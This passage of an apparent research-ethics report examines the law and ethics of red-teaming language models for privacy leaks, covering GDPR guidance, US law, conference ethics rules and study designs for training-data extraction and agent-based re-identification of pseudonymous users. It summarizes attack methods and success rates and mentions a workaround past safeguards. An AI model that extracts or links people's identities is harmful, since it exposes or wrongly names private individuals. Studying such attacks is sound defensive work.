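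This standard is demanding because the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". A low average rate of disclosure, like GPT-2's, doesn't make a model anonymous if it reveals even a few people's details. The standard also becomes harder to meet as attacks become easier, so a model that qualified as anonymous in 2024 might not qualify now.

A developer can hardly show that extraction is unlikely without trying it. The EDPB tells regulators to look at the scope, frequency and quality of a developer's tests, and at records of who ran them, when and how. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the GDPR on that ground alone. To support its statement that extraction is possible, the EDPB itself relies on published research,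 including the GPT-2 study, that processed real people's data without asking them.

France's regulator, the CNIL, turns this into practical instructions for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer that trained a model on personal data will in most cases have to attack it and record the results. Warning signs include rare or repeated records in the training data, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and published attacks that worked on similar models. A test may still be needed even when none of these signs is present. If a developer accepts that a model contains personal data but claims that a product built around it does not disclose any, attack tests on the product are always necessary.

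The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack extracts personal data, the developer must establish what type of data it is, and may then stop or continue. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on pseudonymized medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can run harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

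If the hospital stops testing, it avoids further attempts to extract patients' records but may have to adopt stricter protections than it needs. It would get a more precise answer by continuing, but that requires trying to extract those records. The CNIL lets the developer choose and does not rank the two options. Outside testers could reasonably choose to stop. One verified extraction is enough to rebut a claim that a model is anonymous, so a team needs more cases only if it wants to measure how often leaks occur or what kinds of data are at risk.

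Besides written guidance, official support for testing includes software development and research funding. The CNIL's *PANAME* project set out to build a shared software library for privacy tests over 18 months, with France's cybersecurity agency and two other partners. Canada's privacy commissioner funded *Large Language Models and the Disappearing Private Sphere* (Cappello, Dada and colleagues, 2024), which reports original experiments on how readily different models leak private information.

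The EDPB and CNIL guidance does not give an outside tester a legal basis, because it addresses developers and the organizations that deploy models. A developer's duty to test does not extend to an outsider with an account. The guidance does help the tester argue legitimate interest, since a regulator that expects developers to run a test would struggle to call the same test pointless.

Under the CNIL guidance, a successful test also means that the developer has to consider whether the extraction was a data breach and, if the breach is likely to put people at risk, notify the regulator within 72 hours. The developer should also try to find out who has exploited the weakness, so a tester needs good records of every query. The CNIL adds that the developer isn't always at fault for a breach, for instance if it tested properly and attacks later advanced in a way it couldn't have foreseen.

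### Where the proposed amendments stand

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, includes several changes to the GDPR that would help researchers. It would define scientific research and treat reusing personal data for research as automatically compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. It would also widen the exceptions to the duty to inform people about the use of their data, particularly in research, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*.

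The most disputed change concerned the definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that under the Commission's text, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. That might have helped organizations that publish pseudonymized interviews, but it would have done little for a team trying to identify the interviewees, since the team would hold personal data as soon as it succeeded.

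On October 21, 2026, the member states' governments announced their own position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymization. They would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. A joint draft by two of its committees largely preserves existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A team planning a study now should therefore work from the GDPR as it stands.

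### Permission from the system's owner

A team that meets all of these data-protection duties still needs permission to attack somebody else's system. The simplest solution is to run an open-weight model on the team's own machines, provided that the license allows adversarial testing. The terms of service for commercial chatbots commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or extracting underlying data. A company usually responds to a violation by closing the account, which can end a study halfway through, but it could also sue for breach of contract.

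In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they merely use permitted access for an improper purpose. After that ruling, it is fairly safe legally for a tester to type questions into a chatbot from a paid account. Permission matters much more when an agent reads a company's live database, as Codewall's did at McKinsey.

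The Department of Justice added some protection in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a security flaw if the testing is "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and the results are used mainly to improve security or safety. The policy is not a statute, so the department can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether a memorized phone number counts as a "security flaw". A test that exposes a private individual's address is hard to reconcile with the condition about avoiding harm, unless the team has kept the exposure very small.

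Some companies promise not to sue people who test their systems under published rules. Most of these promises were first written for ordinary software flaws, so a tester has to check whether they also cover a model's outputs. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to go further and protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts as well as from legal action, because the threat of suspension was already discouraging research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects organizations with outside security testers, published a standard commitment for AI testing that organizations can adopt. It covers only systems that the adopting organization controls.

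When a company promises not to take legal action against a tester, it gives up only its own claims, not those of the people whose data the test exposes. This limit matters more here than in ordinary security work. A developer's written permission is no defense if one of those people complains to a privacy regulator.

Permission can also be hard to get. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how the wording of testers' instructions affects the harmful output they find. They ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models whose licenses allowed this, and repeated the work on one commercial model family they were authorized to test. They also asked several other companies for permission to test closed models, but none replied, and the team did not test those models.

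Feffer and colleagues' study did not seek personal data, so it posed less risk to outsiders than an extraction study would. The team included four Google employees and had funding from the US Department of Defense and others, so a smaller group can hardly count on a better response. They were right not to treat silence as consent, but they acknowledge that this narrowed their choice of models. If every careful team does the same, companies can avoid independent scrutiny by not replying to requests, and the published evidence will be mostly about open models. A team that thinks the public interest justifies testing without permission should put that argument to its ethics board and a lawyer before it starts.

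### One study in three places

Suppose a team wants to query a commercial chatbot through a paid account to look for people's memorized contact details. The team expects some of these people to live in Germany and some of the output to mention their health.

**A US university** has the lightest legal duties. Its ethics board may find the study exempt, although the unknown training data makes that less certain. The GDPR covers organizations outside Europe only in some situations, such as when they monitor the behavior of people in the EU. Collecting phone numbers once is probably not monitoring, but compiling a profile from ten years of someone's posts might be. The US has no general federal privacy law, and most state privacy laws are aimed at businesses. The university's main risks are breaching the chatbot's terms of service and being sued by its developer. If a colleague in Germany helps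 design the study, however, the German university may become a joint controller, which would bring the study under the GDPR.

**A German university** has to satisfy the whole GDPR. As a public body doing its public task, it generally can't rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so it needs one in the law of its state. It also needs a research exception for the health data. Without consent, German law generally allows this only if the value of the research clearly outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The university's data-protection officer should advise on the impact assessment, and the team has to inform the people whose information it finds or justify not doing so.

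Testers also risk criminal prosecution. German law punishes anyone who overcomes a security measure to reach data not meant for them, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's trained refusals count as such a measure. Courts have been strict about conventional systems. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password stored in plain text in a company's software to open its database, where he found that data about other businesses' customers was exposed. The justice ministry published a draft exemption for security research in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed within days. A team should check whether a later government has revived it.

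**A company testing its own chatbot** doesn't need anyone's permission, and usually no ethics board has authority over the work. If the company is based in the EU or offers the chatbot there, the GDPR applies, and legitimate interest is a natural legal basis because regulators expect such tests. The company also holds the training data, so it can confirm a match without searching the web or sending the text to anyone. But a test meant only to improve a product may not count as scientific research, in which case the company can't use the research exception for health data. A Berlin start-up testing the same chatbot from outside has the same problem, and it also lacks the developer's permission and the training data.

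## Review by conferences and inside companies

When an ethics board declines a study or never hears of it, scientific conference reviewers are usually the next outsiders to judge it. The leading computer-security conferences assess a paper's ethics as well as its technical merit, whether or not the law counts the work as human-subjects research. Their rules also apply to company researchers and independent testers who want to publish there, whom the Common Rule mostly doesn't cover. A team that posts its findings online instead, as Codewall did, can avoid this review.

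### The Menlo Report

Most of the conferences' rules draw on the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer and network research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It grew out of a dispute over whether researchers may infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Three of its four principles come from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document that underlies American rules on medical research. All four apply to someone like Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 produced.

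Under the principle of respect for persons, researchers should obtain informed consent and protect people who can't protect themselves. It also covers people a study affects without targeting them, including Peter W. Nobody could have asked for his consent in advance, so the principle applies mostly to what the team did next, such as masking the number.

Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should weigh harms against benefits and minimize the harms. The harm to Peter W. was slight because a few researchers read a number he had posted himself, and the benefit was a warning to everyone whose data later models might memorize. The balance would be different for a woman who had moved to escape a violent partner. The team often can't tell from the output whether the person it has found is in that kind of danger.

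Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. A team that tests a model on the members of one small support forum, because their posts are easy to match, puts the whole burden on people who may already be struggling. The GPT-2 team avoided singling anyone out by extracting text indiscriminately, but this still turned up two people from the GamerGate logs.

The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, covers legal compliance, openness about methods, and accountability for the results. Openness is difficult here because a full description of the method helps other people obtain the same phone number.

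Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out that the Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it. The report was never binding, so this has no legal effect, but it leaves no official body to update a text written long before chatbots. Conferences were slow to adopt the report. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), a study of ethics rules at security conferences, found no call for papers before 2022 that mentioned it. Researchers interviewed for the study considered the report not very "actionable".

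### What USENIX Security required in 2026

The USENIX Security Symposium, where the GPT-2 paper appeared in 2021, is one of the four leading security conferences. In 2025 it became the first of the four to require every paper to discuss ethics, but USENIX, the association that runs it, did not insist that authors follow its guidelines exactly. Under stricter rules for 2026, USENIX asked for an appendix of up to one page that either analyzed the stakeholders, meaning everyone the work might affect, or justified using another method. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

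Authors had to list the stakeholders and explain how the research affected each of them and how its publication might. They had to describe their precautions and any remaining harm, and separately justify doing the research and publishing it. USENIX recognized violations of rights as well as tangible harms, and its examples include studying data that people "expect and desire to be private". A team therefore has to do more than show that nobody lost money or received a threatening call.

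*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps with the first step by listing 13 kinds of stakeholder. It classes people whose personal data appears in a study as direct stakeholders, alongside participants and the research team, so this includes affected people who don't count as "human subjects" under the Common Rule. The guide also includes adversaries, since it defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the outcome. It recommends repeating the analysis once the detailed design is ready.

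Consider again the team that queries a commercial chatbot through a paid account to look for memorized contact details. A short version of its analysis might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Effect of the research | Effect of publication | Precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People whose details come out | Strangers read their details without consent | Readers may trace a masked example or repeat the attack | Stop at a fixed number of cases; mask everything |
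| Other people in the training data | None | Attackers may find them, or a fix may protect them | Tell the developer before publishing |
| The developer | Cost of the queries; breach of its terms | Criticism; pressure to fix the model | Keep the number of queries low |
| Other users of the chatbot | Slower service if the team sends too many queries | Exposure, if the model was trained on their conversations | Limit the rate of queries; report such output at once |
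| The research team | Distressing text; a closed account; legal claims | Public criticism | Take legal advice; let junior members decline |

The reasons for proceeding are harder to write than the table, because beneficence and respect for persons will often conflict. A small exposure may protect many people, but none of those exposed agreed to it. USENIX allowed authors to go ahead in such a case if they explained why they gave one principle more weight. This team could argue that invented data can't test the developer's statement that its chatbot doesn't reveal contact details, and that 20 verified cases would be enough to refute it, though its argument for extracting 2,000 would be weaker.

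The guidelines also bar authors from justifying an experiment by pointing to an earlier paper that did the same thing, because the benefits of repeating it may no longer outweigh its harms. The GPT-2 study showed that extraction was possible, so a new team needs a better reason than showing it again. Authors who break a service's terms must at least have assessed the risk and concluded that it was appropriate. This is more permissive than the approach of Feffer and colleagues, who left out models they had no permission to test.

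USENIX also called it unethical to foresee a bad outcome, go ahead anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. This was probably aimed at teams that skip precautions they could have taken, since a literal reading would rule out nearly every extraction study, where exposing somebody's details is the expected result. An extraction team should be able to show that its precautions were in place before the first query.

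According to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July, the ethics appendix for the 2027 conference is "no longer mandatory", though strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organizers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis and want to concentrate on new or substantial risks of harm. A team that submits an extraction study by the next deadline, January 26, 2027, would be wise to include the appendix.

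### How other conferences differ

The other three leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). For 2026, CCS required an ethics section only in papers that raise concerns, such as those involving user data or flaws in real systems. An extraction study would meet that description. CCS told authors that ethics board approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show ethical conduct.

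For red-teaming, "not strictly necessary" in that statement means that a company team or an independent researcher can publish without a board, and that a university team doesn't need a board's approval for work outside the board's authority. "Not always sufficient" means that a board's decision that a study is exempt doesn't settle whether the study is ethical. USENIX also held that board approval isn't always sufficient, because boards can't be expected to know computer security or its norms. CCS also referred authors to the USENIX guidelines for 2026, so the guidelines remain in use elsewhere even though USENIX has made its own appendix optional.

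According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security, the IEEE symposium and NDSS each have an ethics committee, while CCS leaves ethics review to the senior researchers in charge of each subject area. The committees date from the early 2020s, and interviewees linked them partly to the "hypocrite commits" dispute. An ordinary reviewer flags a paper, then one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission site. The committee makes a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. They have sometimes accepted a disputed paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page.

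Flagging a paper for ethics review depends on the first reviewer noticing a problem. A specialist in model training may see an extraction paper as a result about memorization and not consider whose phone numbers are in it. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers nobody has flagged.

The main machine-learning conferences, where much work on memorization appears, ask for less analysis. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist, and the 2025 version covered possible harms to society and board approval for research with human subjects. A team whose board has found no human subjects can answer "not applicable" on board approval. ICML asks for a short impact statement, and its 2024 instructions included a stock sentence for authors who had nothing particular to report. ICLR has encouraged an ethics statement without requiring one.

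### How much ethical discussion reaches print

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, the year before USENIX's first mandatory sections. Three researchers coded the papers by hand and used a list of search terms to catch anything they missed. Two people independently coded most of the first 460 papers, one person coded each of the rest, and the lead author rechecked a tenth of the total.

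Of the papers reviewed, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers (22%), a weighing of harms and benefits in 159 (14%), and ethics board approval in 121 (10%). Only 36 papers (3%) named the Menlo Report, although 251 contained reasoning that matched at least one of its principles. On justice, 79 papers mentioned compensating participants, but only 18 mentioned fairness or equity.

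The 73% is less worrying than it sounds because most of those papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and did not study people or report specific flaws. Of the 116 papers that did involve human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. The study had no separate category for people like Peter W., who are affected without taking part, so it doesn't measure how often researchers consider them. More papers reported disclosing a flaw than weighed harms against benefits. An extraction team that follows the field's habits would therefore tell the developer and might well do nothing more.

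The same researchers also interviewed 24 people who work in security and privacy. Many relied on instinct and experience rather than a written framework. One said that a reviewer can't determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors addressed the issues in writing. The team recruited interviewees through its own professional network, and all of them had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably take the subject more seriously than most.

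Hantke and colleagues studied conference rules by analyzing 99 calls for papers going back to 1998, 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms. They also interviewed 20 researchers, half senior and half junior. They report that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle after ethics sections became mandatory, mainly because the sections were missing.

The conference chairs counted 350 rejections for breaking submission rules among the 2,385 papers submitted that year, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The total reflects authors who overlooked or ignored a new formal rule, and is almost no guide to how many studies were unethical. The drop between cycles suggests that authors learned the rule quickly, but not necessarily that they learned to think about ethics.

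### Review that comes after the harm

By the time a conference reviewer reads an extraction paper, the model has produced the phone numbers and the team has read them, so rejecting the paper doesn't undo the exposure. Interviewees in both studies raised this objection, and I see no good answer to it for the research itself.

Before publication, a committee can still ask the authors to mask an example better, delete a data file or delay the paper until the developer has fixed the model, and most people in the training data are exposed only if others learn the attack.

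Rejecting a paper does not necessarily keep it from the public, since the authors can publish elsewhere. One researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. USENIX also lets authors post a paper online while it is under review, so the details may be public before any committee has read them.

Conference rules may do more good by influencing teams in advance. Several people Sri Ramulu and colleagues spoke to had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. Abandoned studies don't appear in the published record, so nobody knows how common this is or whether the rules contributed.

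Two proposals would move the review earlier. The first is pre-registration, an established practice in medicine and the social sciences in which researchers file their plan before they collect data. An extraction team would record which model it will query, how many cases it needs, when it will stop and what it will do with the output. The plan would have to stay sealed until publication, because making it public earlier would alert the developer and potential attackers. Filing a plan doesn't require anyone to approve it, so pre-registration would mainly expose teams that went beyond what they had promised.

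The second is the federated review board, which Hantke and colleagues credit to Dirksen and colleagues (2024). Institutions would pool their reviewers, so that a team could get an early opinion from people who understand the technology even if its own university has nobody suitable. This fits red-teaming better than pre-registration does, because somebody could say no. It needs staff and money, though, and at least four of the senior interviewees thought that even letting authors consult the existing committees early was unrealistic. An advisory service of that kind once existed but closed for lack of interest. One explanation was that the authors who most need advice don't realize they have an ethical problem.

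More rules could also produce more box-ticking. Two junior researchers admitted to copying ethics text from other papers or having a language model write it. A former chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the mandatory sections, mainly because of the automatic rejections. One senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

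Hantke and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the sections mandatory, with a short checklist to exempt papers that raise no issues. One of the four, Ben Stock, co-chaired USENIX Security 2026 and therefore has a stake in the policy, though the paper reports plenty of criticism of it. The case for a mandatory section is strong for an extraction study, whether or not pure cryptography papers should need one. The team can get most of the benefit without waiting for reform by writing the one-page analysis before the first query and showing it to someone outside the project.

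### Review inside companies

Conferences can review only the work that companies choose to submit. A developer that tests its own chatbot for leaks and keeps the results to itself answers to its own reviewers, if it has any, and to regulators where data-protection law applies.

Companies have published more about their tests than about who approves them. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, which could interpret images, describes a test of whether the model would identify people in photographs. OpenAI used existing collections of pictures for public figures and photos of its own employees for private individuals. Using employees was considerate because a company can at least ask them, although some may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI does not explain in the card who approved the test or how it obtained the employees' agreement.

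Some companies have something closer to an ethics board. Microsoft Research has its own institutional review board. Facebook created an internal review process after a public outcry in 2014 over an experiment on its users' emotions. Two employees wrote in 2016 that research managers cleared simple studies themselves and sent harder ones to a group drawn from several departments. Both arrangements were designed for research on people, so a privacy test could avoid them, as it can avoid a university board, on the grounds that it studies a model.

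Internal review may also put the company's interests ahead of those of affected people. Reuters reported in February 2021 that Google's lawyers had required changes to a paper co-written by Carlini about data leaking from language models, including replacing "concerns" with "considerations". Google replied that it did not object to the topic and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. In either account, the dispute was about wording and legal exposure, and it became public only because somebody leaked an email.

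Two of the people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed were critical of industry practice. One, an industry researcher, thought academics were too cautious and companies "dramatically under-cautious". The other said companies don't usually have an ethics department to contact, and that one project got board approval only through its university partners. Two interviews can't show what is normal across the industry, and neither person was talking specifically about privacy tests of AI models.

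Outsiders generally can't find out how many people's details a company's testers have extracted, how long the company keeps them, or whether an internal reviewer has ever stopped a test. European regulators can demand some of this information because they expect developers to keep records of their test attacks, but the records needn't be public. Companies could disclose a good deal without helping attackers, including how many tests used real people's data, the job titles of those who approved them, and how many tests those reviewers changed or refused.

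## Choosing test data and handling what comes out

The choice of test data usually affects how many people a study exposes more than any later precaution does. Researchers have six main options, ranked here from least to most exposing.

| Test data | Who is exposed | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented records | Nobody | Whether a model gives away or links records placed in front of it | What the model memorized in training |
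| Planted markers | Nobody, unless the surrounding training data is real | How readily a given training run memorizes text | What a finished commercial model has memorized |
| Volunteers' own data | People who agreed | Whether the model is right, confirmed by the person concerned | How people who would refuse would fare |
| Old public datasets | People who never agreed, through details long in circulation | Whether real details come out of a model known to have trained on them | Much about models whose training data is secret |
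| Self-identified profiles stripped of names | People who published their own names, and strangers named by mistake | Success and error rates, because the right answer is known | How easily people who hide can be found |
| People who expected anonymity | People who relied on staying unnamed, and strangers named by mistake | Whether an attack works on its real targets | Exact accuracy, because usually nobody can confirm a match |

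A reviewer could reasonably rank old public datasets and self-identified profiles in either order. People with self-identified profiles chose to link their names to their accounts, whereas people in an old dataset may not have chosen to publish anything. But repeating a phone number that has circulated for 20 years adds little harm, while a re-identification test using self-identified profiles can attribute someone's posts to the wrong person.

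### Tests that expose nobody

Invented records work well for testing how a model treats information it is given. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) made up 60 people and put their records into the confidential instructions of simulated assistants, such as a hospital portal and a tax office. The numbers in the records were invalid by design, so none could belong to a real person. The smaller version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, disclosed another person's details in 26% of direct requests and in 96% of requests where the user stated a wrong value and asked for a correction. A hospital considering Apertus can learn from these results without exposing any patient's information.

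Invented records can also test re-identification. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tables with exactly one made-up person in common. They kept the tables fixed and changed only the user's request. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases even when the user asked for routine analysis and showed no interest in identifying anyone. The tables were deliberately simple, with ten records each and no near-duplicates. Lermen and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to build realistic synthetic data for this kind of test.

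A model can't have memorized records that it never saw in training. Planted markers, often called canaries, partly fill this gap. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write unusual passages, added 3,000 of them to a training set and held back another 3,000 as a control. They then showed the trained model the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each passage and asked for the next ten. Their measure of memorization was

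*L*<sub>*d*</sub> = |{*c* ∈ *C*<sub>in</sub> : δ(*c*) ≤ *d*}| − |{*c* ∈ *C*<sub>out</sub> : δ(*c*) ≤ *d*}|

where *C*<sub>in</sub> is the set of inserted passages, *C*<sub>out</sub> is the control set, and δ(*c*) is the number of edits needed to turn the model's completion into the true ending. Subtracting the control count removes endings that the model could have guessed. The researchers could read the passages freely and repeat them in training to see how repetition raises the risk. Repeating a real person's email would make that email easier to extract.

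Markers can give false reassurance, however. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim memorization doesn't necessarily predict what plain questions can draw out. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, researchers took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced under attack and gave it all but the ending of each. ChatGPT supplied the exact ending for only 3.5% of them, so a marker test run that way would have made it look safe. *Hubble* (2025), which inserted biographies into training data and had models reconstruct the missing details, describes its basic measurements as lower bounds.

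A study can help attackers even if it exposes no real person's information. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) used only invented secrets and public benchmarks, but its ethics statement warns that knowing which conditions increase memorization could inform attempts to extract training data. Using markers also doesn't make the rest of a training set harmless. Mitchell and colleagues planted their markers among emails from the energy company Enron and used some real Enron emails as a comparison set of markers.

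### Volunteers

A volunteer can agree in advance, rule out topics she doesn't want searched, and confirm whether the model identified her correctly. Her confirmation also has scientific value, because matches in re-identification studies are often hard to verify.

Published examples are hard to find. Ko and colleagues came close when they gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from the logs of an internal group with at most 12 users. The agent correctly named one member, and the team could check the name against the group's membership. In describing the test, they don't say whether the members had agreed to it.

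People with the most to lose are the least likely to volunteer, and volunteers' conversations may mention relatives and colleagues who have not consented. In extraction tests, the model may not have memorized a particular volunteer's phone number, so a team might need thousands of volunteers to find a handful of leaks. Recruiting people whose details appear on many web pages, such as maintainers of open-source software, would improve the odds but make the sample less typical.

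### Why so many studies use the Enron emails

Enron collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained Enron employees' emails while investigating manipulation of energy markets, and posted them online in 2003. Researchers cleaned up the collection, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University hosted a version with about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers.

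Companies don't normally publish their email, so researchers had almost nothing else like it. The emails became useful for a second reason when they were included in The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, because researchers could then be sure that certain models had trained on them. For *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) chose GPT-J partly because its exact training data was available and partly because earlier studies had used it. They started with a list of names and phone numbers that other researchers had compiled from the emails with GPT-4, and kept 2,080 people who had a single number. They used 128 of these people to help construct the attack and tested it on the rest. Simple questions recovered fewer than 1% of the numbers, but with about 2,300 queries per person the rate reached 6.86%, or about one person in 15.

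Enron employees wrote these emails to colleagues on a company system. They never agreed to have them published, used to train language models or made a standard target for attacks. The spouses, friends and clients who wrote to them had often never worked at Enron. Most of these people had no part in the fraud, so Cohen asks researchers to be sensitive to their privacy. Some employees asked for messages to be removed, but deleting a message from one copy of the dataset doesn't delete it from the others.

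Researchers who keep using the emails can fairly argue that one more study adds little exposure after two decades. That defense is weaker when a team creates something new from the emails. A list that pairs names with phone numbers is easier to misuse than half a million messages, even if many of the numbers are probably dead office lines. *PII-Compass* also prints one named person's full number, which adds nothing to its evidence. The results also don't transfer easily to chatbots, because Nakka and colleagues tested only a base model, which lacks the later training to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

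An old, public dataset can still belong at the bottom of the ranking. In 2006 the internet company AOL released users' search histories with numbers in place of names, then withdrew them within days, but copies survived. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which users had searched for themselves, gave an agent 40 of the others and confirmed the identities of ten people. Linking a name to such a history can reveal that person's illnesses, legal disputes and family crises. The team's ethics board approved the work as research on existing data, and the team wrote in their impact statement that the goal was "not to re-identify real individuals", although their agent did so.

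The same paper contains a better design, which measures how well an agent can link records without naming anybody. Ko and colleagues took anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released, copied a small part of each user's ratings with deliberate inaccuracies, and asked an agent to find the original among 1,000 records. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older algorithm.

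### How Lermen and colleagues tested re-identification

A re-identification test needs a known right answer, but a person whose identity is already known isn't really anonymous. Lermen and colleagues dealt with this by starting with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles.

A language model summarized each user's posts and removed anything that would lead directly to the user, such as personal web addresses, account names and code repositories. It replaced distinctive project names with general descriptions. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names, since an anonymous user might well mention these. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person, which cost $1 to $4 per profile. The team ran similar tests on two small groups of Reddit users who had also revealed their identities, and on interviews that Anthropic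 had already redacted.

| People tested | Number | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of names that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users who linked to LinkedIn | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit academics with real names as usernames | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users who posted their LinkedIn address | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

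(The Hacker News results add up to 337, and the paper doesn't account for the missing user.)

For larger tests, the team built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the owners' accounts. An older method adapted from the Netflix research found 0.1%.

The team also split Reddit users' histories into two parts, by community or by date, and tested whether the system could match the parts. When the parts were a year apart, it matched about a third of the users, again with 99% of matches correct. A match connected a person only to their own earlier posts, so these tests produced no names.

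The split histories do carry some risk, because they came from ordinary Reddit users who hadn't identified themselves. The system summarized each person's most distinctive traits, and its filter was designed to keep comments that revealed health conditions, religion or sexual orientation. The team therefore held sensitive profiles of thousands of people. A leak of those summaries would be worse than a leak of the original comments, because the summaries bring together the details that make each person recognizable. The team did not release the processed data.

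For ethical reasons, Lermen and colleagues did not try to name the owner of any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit account. This protected people but made the results harder to interpret, since users who link to LinkedIn may also be careless about what else they reveal. The team accepts that this may have inflated its success rates, but argues that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to other people. The agent's results give some reason to doubt that. The share of correct names fell to 72% among the Reddit academics, although the agent named only 18 people in that group.

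### Was the exception for the interviews justified?

The 33 scientists had not published their names alongside their words. The agent proposed 11 names. The team checked each name against the transcript. It judged nine correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named scientist's academic profile.

The paper's ethics section defends this test by noting that an earlier study by Li had already run a similar attack on the same interviews. This defense is weak because Li confirmed only six matches. If both teams' matches are correct, the new test exposed at least three scientists for the first time.

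A better argument for using the interviews is that they added new findings. The agent identified 27% of the scientists, compared with 67% of the Hacker News users. This suggests that tests on self-identified profiles overstate how easily other people can be found, though some of the gap may come from refusals, which the paper counts together with non-answers. Developers would also want to know that the agent succeeded without the workaround Li had used to get past safeguards.

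However, the evidence is weakest for the people with the most at stake, because, as the team acknowledges, nobody can fully verify the nine matches. The team could have asked Anthropic, where one of its members worked, to invite some of the interviewees to take part. If the company could still reach them, the team would have had both consent and confirmed answers. The exception was defensible as a small check on the main experiment, but the paper doesn't explain why the check needed all 33 interviews.

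Ko and colleagues also tested the interviews and confirmed six matches. They can't tell whether these are the same six people Li found, because neither team disclosed names. Withholding names protects the scientists from public exposure, but each new team then has to identify them again. A data holder could reduce this repetition by keeping a confidential list of confirmed matches and telling later teams what earlier ones had established.

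### What a wrong match does to the person named

Lermen and colleagues' agent gave 33 wrong names across its four tests. For the Hacker News and Reddit users, the team knew the right answers and could discard the wrong ones immediately. Errors are more dangerous when nobody knows the right answer. According to Li, some of the interviewed scientists described uses of AI that may have broken their institutions' or journals' rules. If an agent names the wrong scientist, she may have to answer for something she didn't do, and the real interviewee could clear her only by giving up anonymity. The wrongly named scientist was never in the dataset, so no consent form covers her and the data holder has no reason to have her contact details.

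At scale, wrong names could outnumber right ones. Lermen and colleagues give the share of names that are right as

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

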